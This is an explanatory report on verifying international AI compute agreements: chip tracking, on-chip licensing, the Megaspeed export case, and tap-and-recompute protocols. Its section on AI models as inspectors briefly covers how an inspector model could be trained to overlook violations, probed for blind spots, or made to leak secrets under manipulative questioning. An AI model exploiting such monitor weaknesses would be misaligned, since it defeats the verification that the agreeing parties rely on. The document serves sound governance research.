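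Combining several kinds of evidence can shorten the list of suspected sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images and electricity records independent, so a site that escapes one may still show up in the other. The two are less independent for false alarms, because the same harmless site could look suspicious in both. A refrigerated warehouse, for example, has chillers outside and uses electricity around the clock.

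Purchase records are more likely to rule out the warehouse, because it has no reason to buy AI chips. If they ruled out 99 per cent of the 10,000 innocent buildings, 100 would remain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests using the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. These records could help identify a site even if its chips were smuggled.

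### Evidence that does not depend on size

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that spreading training over many small sites weakens rules based on site size. Enforcement then has to rely more on tracking chips, people and money than on spotting conspicuous buildings. Rahman recommends measures including a chip registry, whistleblower programmes and inspections at short notice.

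| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, since nobody has tried the measures against a secret training project. He rates the registry, a record of who holds each chip and where, highest overall. A scattered project uses its chips less efficiently and so needs more of them, which makes it harder to supply entirely with unregistered chips. But many chips already in use cannot report their location, and replacing them with newer ones would take years.

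The more people a project involves, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 39 per cent with 50 insiders and above 99 per cent with 500. Under a government that punishes informants severely, each insider's chance might be only 0.01 per cent, and the chance of a report from 500 insiders would then be about 5 per cent a year. This helps explain why Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to work well against companies and badly against states.

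Rewards can make insiders more willing to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would introduce a similar scheme for violations of chip export rules. Rahman proposes a similar programme for reports of unauthorised training. Unlike new chip functions, such a programme could start immediately and cover hardware already in use.

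Financial investigators can look for unreported projects. A large training project is expensive even when its sites are small, and Rahman argues that purchases on this scale are easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies. But a state can pay for a project from a secret budget, so other governments would depend more on their intelligence services to find it.

Inspections can then settle whether a suspected site contains a data centre, and records or staff at one site may lead inspectors to the others. Rahman recommends coordinating visits across the suspected network rather than inspecting one site at a time. Inspectors still need to know where to go and to gain access, which may explain why Rahman rates inspections only medium.

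The search would be more manageable if governments could reliably track every new chip. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, governments would then only have to find hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. Some of those chips would wear out, but better algorithms would make the rest more useful to a violator. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then two years from now 1,000 hidden chips could do work that takes 36,000 today.

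## Tracking chips and building controls into them

Governments have a chance to track every new AI chip because very few companies can make one. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print a chip's circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading processors, and its only rivals at that level are Samsung and Intel. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and the US government restricted its export in a December 2024 rule in the Federal Register.

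A government with authority over one of these companies can attach conditions to every chip that depends on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using this influence and warns that it may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and controls built into Nvidia's chips have no effect on Huawei's. Ansari also cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip development.

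### From the factory to the customer

A chip registry can track each chip by a unique identifier from the factory until it is destroyed. Inspectors can then check a random sample of the chips listed at a site instead of all of them. If 5 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 60 will include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Ansari rates registries as near-term, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

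Many AI developers rent their chips, so a chip registry would list the cloud provider, not the developer. Know-your-customer checks can identify the developer. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of a compute threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. At 40 per cent of full speed, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million H100-hours, so a provider could start asking the customer questions at three million.

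Software can also estimate what a customer is doing. Classifiers have distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work. A provider can't see what a customer rents elsewhere, so a limit on total compute works only if providers share their records.

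The US government has already made customer checks a condition of some sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the Chinese buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. BIS therefore depends on a company in a rival country to check who is using the chips.

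### Checking where a chip is

A location check can reveal that a chip has moved even if its owner reports nothing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time t for the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, whose speed c is about 300,000 km per second, so

distance ≤ c × t / 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and rarely follow a straight line. Any extra delay makes the chip seem farther away, so an owner can't make a distant chip seem close as long as the key stays inside the chip.

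If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. Using more servers narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of every server that received a quick reply. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

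CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious and expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It recommends combining these signals with physical inspections, because the signals are cheaper than inspections to extend to millions of chips, and inspectors can investigate when something looks wrong. CSET expects such a system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

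A chip that fails to reply may just be broken, switched off or on an isolated network. If the system covered five million chips and 1 per cent of them failed to reply in a week, investigators would have 50,000 cases to explain. The check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in a Malaysian data centre passes even if a company in Beijing is renting it over the internet.

### Meters, licences and guarantee processors

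The next group of proposals would change the chip itself. A meter would count the operations a chip performs, which matters most in case A, where a known developer exceeds a training limit. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s can perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent of full speed and 8.6 × 10²⁵ at full speed. If the limit were 5 × 10²⁵, an inspector who knew only the number of chips couldn't tell whether the developer had crossed it. With meter readings, the inspector could tell if they also knew which chips had worked on the same model.

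The H100 already has counters of this kind, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. A more secure design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add protection against physical attack.

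A meter can also enforce a limit. Under offline licensing, each chip has an allowance of computation. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number together with a new allowance, and the chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built in. Each request uses a new number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. In one version, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

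Expiring licences could help with case B, where a group trains a model at undeclared sites, because the authority can stop a missing chip without finding it. If each allowance covers 30 days of work, a smuggled chip gives at most 30 days of full-speed use. A shorter allowance would make smuggling less worthwhile, but lawful users would have less time to renew if the authority's servers failed.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would combine metering, licensing and proof of what a chip has computed. A second "guarantee processor" would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor the instructions and data going in and out. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Nobody has published how much this monitoring would slow the chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early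 ones may have to compromise on security.

Rival countries would also have to trust the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with all data passing through both. If the two processors gave different outputs, the device would lock. A back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other, so countries outside the blocs could trust the device unless they expected the two sides to collude. The duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

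Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, and they accept that some people would still get small amounts of unmonitored compute. Their system is meant for the most powerful models. It would do almost nothing in case C, where an individual commits a crime with a downloaded model on ordinary hardware.

### How soon the controls could be ready

| Mechanism | Readiness according to Ansari |
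|---|---|
| Export controls and physical inspections | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licences that resist a determined state | Need research and development |
| FlexHEGs | Need research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

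The least mature mechanisms are mostly the ones an international treaty would need most. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls built into chips, and that wide deployment would take about four more years. If they started now, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Better algorithms could make much of that effort obsolete. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, then by mid-2032 a single H100 could train a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today in about two weeks. At threefold a year, seven H100s could do it in 100 days. Nobody knows whether either rate will last that long. But built-in controls would probably arrive too late to contain abilities AI already has, and be more useful for limiting the largest training runs of the 2030s.

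Some sceptics reject the whole approach. Ansari considers Mueller's objection the strongest. Mueller argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he calls unrealistic at best. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so quickly that fixed thresholds are shortsighted.

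Mueller's objection is convincing for small models, because lowering a threshold far enough to cover them would burden ordinary research and business. It is weaker for frontier training, because it is unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the frontier, and chips spread over many buildings would still have meters and need their licences renewed. These controls would have to cover specialised data-centre chips, which are a small part of the world's computers. Hooker's objection applies to metering even if the hardware works perfectly, since an accurate count of operations doesn't measure danger.

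### What the Megaspeed case shows about export controls

US export controls are the largest existing test of enforcement through chips. The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported about 50,000 more Nvidia processors than Nvidia could count at Megaspeed's sites. The company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer and provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It says it runs a lawful business and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

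Global News reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singapore's police. But a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

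A registry with location checks could have shown much sooner whether chips were missing. If 50,000 of 136,000 registered processors had been elsewhere, checking ten at random would have found at least one missing about 99 per cent of the time. But the reported shipments continued after both the seller and the government had become suspicious, and better tracking would have made little difference to the decision to continue them.

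Pressure inside the government may also have hampered the investigation. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through the official in charge of export controls or get his approval first. BIS staff also had to avoid mentioning Megaspeed in outside communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. These instructions came in the weeks after Nvidia's general counsel called the official about the case. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement work.

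Other governments could investigate independently, but under their own laws and with their own evidence. Singapore suspected false declarations about servers that passed through its territory, but did not find enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed a crime. Malaysia announced in November 2026 that it was investigating whether chips had left the country again. The US Justice Department's criminal investigation continues, and nobody has proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

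### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy the best US chips could still rent them in another country, apparently within the law. BIS issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre gives companies based in China, or in any of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed for a year, that many chips could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that poses a systemic risk.

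Global News reported that the rule took effect immediately, while Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported a 90-day delay. The rule ties the date to publication in the Federal Register, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives that date as 19 November. The 90-day figure probably refers to a separate deadline. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

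The rule makes chip sellers monitor their customers' customers. A seller must obtain information about the data centre's own checks, including who owns or controls the companies that rent from it. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This puts pressure on data centres that no US inspector could visit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre also needs permission if, after the sale, it starts using the chips to serve restricted companies above the threshold.

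Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data centres that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A centre with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold. The government's rule also has a large gap, because it doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. If a court ruled that BIS lacks this authority, customer checks abroad would lose much of their force until Congress granted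 it.

It is too early to measure the rule's full effect on Chinese developers, but more postponed releases like Zhipu's could widen the open-weight lag. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised measures to protect the country's interests. That response illustrates why one country's export controls are a poor substitute for an agreement: the country they target has a strong incentive to build its own chips and no reason to help enforce them.

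### Congress and compulsory tracking

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Megaspeed scandal increased support in Congress for stricter controls. On 3 December, congressional leaders finished clearing three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but none was law yet.

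| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access |
| Match Act | Restrict chipmaking equipment further, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying US controls abroad |

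In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Foster's account in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Tracking is therefore clearly possible when owners cooperate, but it is less certain how well the software would work against an owner who wants to deceive it.

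The Chip Security Act may also require less than its name suggests. The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and allow it to accept periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

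Tracking works better when the countries along a chip's route cooperate. In November the United States and nine partners, including Singapore, signed a declaration committing them to work together against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The list of signatories in VOA (2026) does not include Malaysia, where Megaspeed used data centres, or the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

### Who can switch off the chips

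These mechanisms centralise different amounts of power. A registry or location check gives its operator information, which several governments could share. Expiring licences let the issuer shut down other people's computers. At present that issuer would probably be the United States or a company under its authority, and Ansari expects many states to refuse this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often the model for AI treaties, inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent but can't switch them off.

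Even tracking needs a trustworthy operator. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, because responsibility is easily lost when a chip changes hands several times. It also recommends that an independent third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The allegations about the Megaspeed investigation suggest that several governments should also have access to the same records, so that no single agency can quietly drop a case.

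Several organisations can also share control over the licences. In a k-of-n signature scheme, n organisations each hold a secret key, and the chips keep running only if at least k organisations sign a renewal. Any n − k + 1 organisations can therefore halt the chips by refusing to sign, because only k − 1 are left. With five key holders and k = 3, any three can keep the chips running and any three can halt them. If k is raised to 4, any two can halt them. The number needed to continue and the number needed to halt always add up to n + 1, so lowering one raises the other.

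Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a scheme of this kind in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Since all three would have to sign, k and n are both 3 and any one body could stop the chips. Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

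Allowing any one organisation to veto makes the system vulnerable to accidents as well as blackmail. Suppose each organisation independently fails to sign in 1 per cent of weeks because of a technical fault or political crisis.

| Signatures needed | How many can halt the chips | Chance of at least one accidental halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Any one | 79% |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | 1.5% |
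| 4 of 5 | Any two | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | 0.05% |

Issuing signatures several weeks in advance would reduce the accidents but also delay a deliberate shutdown. The calculation assumes the organisations fail independently. If one government can put pressure on several of them, dividing the keys provides much less protection than calculated.

In Buterin's scheme, the same signatures work for every device, so the key holders can't keep their own chips running while shutting down a rival's. This protects weaker countries from selective punishment, but it also makes the scheme unsuitable for ordinary violations. If one developer exceeded a training limit, the key holders could stop it only by stopping every other industrial user too, which they would probably hesitate to do. Licences for individual chips would allow a proportionate response, but they would also let the key holders single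 out an opponent.

Parties could also use shared keys more narrowly, to jointly approve individual training runs, an idea Sastry and colleagues consider. According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype, and designers would still have to decide who holds the keys and what happens when one holder doesn't respond. They would also need chips that all parties trust, because a manufacturer with a secret back door could keep its own chips running without anyone's signature.

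## Verification between rivals who do not trust each other

Distrust of foreign chips is a problem for inspectors too. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and Chinese inspectors want to check whether the operator of a US data centre kept to the limit. The operator won't show them the model's weights, the code or customers' conversations. A program could read these secrets and report only the answer, as in OpenMined's exchange with Anthropic, but it has to run on somebody's computer. A computer brought by the inspectors might secretly send them everything it read, and the operator could rig its own computer to find nothing wrong.

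Nobody knows how to build a machine that is powerful enough to solve this problem and that both sides would trust. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and some malicious changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The overview, a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, therefore proposes a system in which each side relies on its own computers and both sides have to inspect and trust only simple parts, such as glass fibres.

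### One protocol, step by step

The system depends on hash functions, which turn any amount of data into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash. An operator that hands over the hash of a record today can't replace the record next month, because the new record would not match the hash. The other side learns nothing about what the record contains, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

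In Cankaya's protocol, the inspecting side is called the verifier. A check works as follows:

1. A network tap copies all the traffic on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. The tap is a simple device that doesn't interpret the traffic. It only computes a hash for each small batch of data.
2. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier through an optical fibre. A glass splitter sends a copy of the same signal to the operator, who confirms that it contains the correct hashes and nothing else.
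3. The operator stores the original data, along with a list of what the servers were supposedly doing at each moment.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator feeds the matching data into a secured evaluation environment inside its own data centre. This contains at least three small clusters of computers. The operator, the verifier and a third party each provide one that they trust.
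6. Each cluster checks that the data matches the hashes, then reruns the computation to see whether it gives the recorded result.
7. Each cluster checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
8. The clusters compare their verdicts. Only a result on which they agree leaves the environment, and both parties receive it.

For example, one of the chosen hashes might cover a customer's request that an approved model supposedly answered. The clusters load that model, give it the same request and check whether it produces the same answer, word for word. If everything matches, the verifier never reads the request and may learn only which hashes passed.

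If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A different result in the rerun could mean that the operator lied about the work or that there was a technical fault. If the clusters' results differ, no verdict leaves the environment and the two sides have to investigate why.

Getting exactly the same result from a model twice is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a tiny difference can change the next word the model writes. The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together, so the operator has to record these details. Cankaya has reproduced a model's arithmetic exactly in this way, but the model had only four billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

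The clusters may also need fast AI chips that neither side fully trusts. A simple trusted computer can give such a chip the inputs but withhold the operator's claimed answer, so that a compromised chip has to do the computation and can't just repeat the answer.

### How many samples are enough

The verifier doesn't have to check everything. Suppose that a share f of the operator's work breaks the rule. One randomly chosen piece is innocent with probability 1 − f, and k pieces are all innocent with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

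1 − (1 − f)^k

| Samples (k) | Chance of detection if 1% of the work is illicit | If 0.1% is illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of samples needed does not depend on the total amount of work. If 1 per cent of the work is illicit, checking 300 random samples gives a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it, whether the data centre handles a million requests or a billion.

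In case A, a known developer exceeds a training limit. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would be 0.8 per cent of that, and about 380 samples spread evenly over the year's computation would find it with 95 per cent probability. If algorithms became six times more efficient, training an equally capable model would take a sixth as many operations, and the verifier would need about 2,300 samples. Taking the extra samples is much easier than searching for buildings a sixth of the size.

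Sampling doesn't work for rules that a single request can break. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. If one of those answers helps somebody design a pathogen, even a million samples would have only about a one in 17,000 chance of including it. The protocol suits rules against activities that need a lot of computation, such as training or running a forbidden model on a large scale.

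Closer checking also produces more false alarms. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If technical faults made one in a million honest samples fail, they would cause at least one false alarm a day. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. But the threat of detection would deter operators less if they could always blame a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

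Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the evaluation environment unnecessary. Such a proof lets the verifier confirm the result of a computation without seeing the data that went into it. With one existing method, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. This is slow, but the verifier could check only a sample of requests. By Cankaya's calculation, 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the day's requests to the 200,000-chip fleet broke the rule. This assumes that the fleet runs a model of the same size. Researchers also haven't worked out how to reproduce the chips' rounding inside such a proof.

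### Declared hardware only

All the samples come from a list of hashes recorded by taps on known cables. In case B, an unknown group trains at undeclared sites, where there is no tap and so nothing to sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes undeclared hardware from the scope of its tap design. An agreement would still need chip tracking and a search for hidden sites.

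Monitoring at declared sites also has a gap. A tap on the outside cables records what enters and leaves, so it is well suited to checking how an operator runs models for customers. But training happens mostly inside the cluster, where the chips exchange far more data than a tap could easily process. To monitor training, the verifier could treat the whole cluster as one unit or sample the internal traffic. Cankaya's draft leaves open whether internal taps would be practical at a realistic cost. This uncertainty matters most for case A, where the rule is about training.

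The verifier could partly close this gap by accounting for the chips' time. If verified work fills 97 per cent of the running time of 10,000 H100s, hidden work can take up at most 3 per cent, or about 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Cankaya's overview refers to then-unpublished research on such accounting.

### What researchers have built

The fingerprinting design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026 gives the most detailed account of the tap, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. The device would hash everything that crosses a data centre's boundary and remove details that could carry hidden messages. Both sides could watch its output through glass splitters.

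The design also has to prevent the verifier from recovering the operator's tokens from their hashes by guessing. Each token a language model produces is typically one of about 200,000 possibilities, so if a hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Hashing many tokens together prevents this, because the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to try.

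Storage would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would have to store at most 1.26 million terabytes a year, which would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre, and packaging the data more sensibly could reduce the storage cost by a factor of 100 or more.

But Cankaya and colleagues did not build the device. They ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that the device is feasible because others have built similar components. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to record its network traffic. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They also acknowledge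 that the design doesn't yet rule out all hidden communication.

Tests on real hardware have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. The article also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms on racks of H100s. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a builder's own demonstration. A pilot on a single rack is still far from showing that verification would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips owned by a hostile government.

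*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues (July 2025), proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips themselves, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to get past all six. If each layer had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation and they were independent, at least one would succeed 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). But a government that frightens its citizens into silence could weaken all three human layers at once. Cankaya's protocol relies mainly on monitoring devices, plus guards and inspections to make sure nobody tampers with them.

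The other assessment, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. Verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified.

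Baker and colleagues sound less optimistic, concluding that researchers must make significant progress on several problems before states can verify compliance with confidence. This is compatible with the Oxford estimate, which depends on governments trying to solve such problems. Even so, adding equipment to existing data centres could be much faster than waiting for new chips with built-in controls, which would probably not be widespread before 2032.

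### An AI model as the inspector

Rerunning a computation shows what the servers did, but some rules depend on what the work was for. Deciding whether a long conversation helped somebody commit fraud takes judgement. A human inspector could decide, but would also remember the conversation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the job to an AI model that both sides accept.

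A classic puzzle illustrates the idea. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptographers solved this long ago with a mathematical protocol. In the proposed alternative, a model reads both numbers and can answer only "first" or "second". Cryptography is the better choice for such a simple question because its guarantees rest on mathematics and the model's do not. But it is impractical for questions about thousands of messy documents. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that running a language model under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token.

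The two sides would first agree on the model, its instructions, the form of the input and the permitted answers. Several conditions must then hold.

| Condition | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The model keeps nothing from one check to the next | Secrets from one check could influence or appear in a later one |
| Data can enter and leave only through agreed channels | Whoever runs the machine could read the secrets |
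| The model can give only a few fixed answers | The answer itself could contain secrets |
| Both sides can confirm which model and instructions are running | One side could substitute its own |
| The model is competent and impartial | The verdict could be wrong even though no secret leaks |

Shumailov and colleagues considered all of this only partly achievable with the technology of early 2025.

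If an inspector must choose among n fixed answers, each reply reveals at most log₂ n bits of information. The inspector in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) can reply only true, false, unsure or error, so each reply reveals at most two bits. A frontier model's weights would be safe because they contain about eight trillion bits. Short secrets are more exposed. A verifier could learn exactly how many chips a site has, if the number is below a million, by asking 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The parties therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers.

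Bias is harder to prevent than leaks, because isolating a model protects the secrets without making the verdict correct. The model's maker could have trained it to overlook certain violations, or it might simply be bad at recognising them. If it recognises a share s of the violations it examines, the chance of detecting at least one becomes

1 − (1 − s × f)^k

If 1 per cent of the work is illicit, a model that detects half of the violations in the samples it checks has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one in 300 samples. But if the model never detects one kind of violation, checking more samples will not reveal it. Both sides can study an open-weight model before they accept it, but an operator can also use its copy to learn which violations the model misses.

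Alternatively, each side could run its own AI inspector in its own cluster. If the operator's model always approved, the two models would disagree as soon as the verifier's found a violation, which would lead to an investigation. This protects against deliberate bias better than against shared blind spots, since AI judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. On questions of judgement, honest models may also disagree so often that the two sides spend much of their time investigating.

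Duddu and He built what they describe as the first working system of the kind Shumailov and colleagues had proposed. It runs a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that outside software can't read and that signs a statement identifying the program it is running. They found that the sealed model's answers could still reveal sensitive inputs, so they trained it to resist manipulative questions and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive information. After these changes, they measured negligible leakage, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

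This approach might suit two banks that want to compare lists of suspicious accounts. But it requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and a Chinese ministry checking a US data centre is unlikely to do that. *Agentic Witnessing* also depends on a trusted execution environment. An AI inspector working between hostile states would have to run on something like Cankaya's three separate clusters.

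### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Such a system would have precedents in nuclear arms control. Cankaya describes devices called information barriers, designed to examine warheads without revealing how they work. One of them, CIVET, uses simple hardware and jointly developed software to analyse a warhead's radiation, and gives inspectors only a yes or a no. The same principle applies to AI, but rerunning a frontier model is far more complex than analysing a radiation measurement.

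Rivals have also tested methods together before agreeing on a treaty. Mark Daley recounts in War on the Rocks that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing techniques that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He recommends similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter cycles.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November with contributions from scholars from both countries, recommends turning broad goals into claims that can be verified, such as "no training run at this site exceeded 10²⁶ operations" instead of the unverifiable "this company develops AI responsibly". Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They don't claim that the technology is ready or that both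 governments would accept it. They think this will take more research and testing, as well as talks with the authorities and industry.

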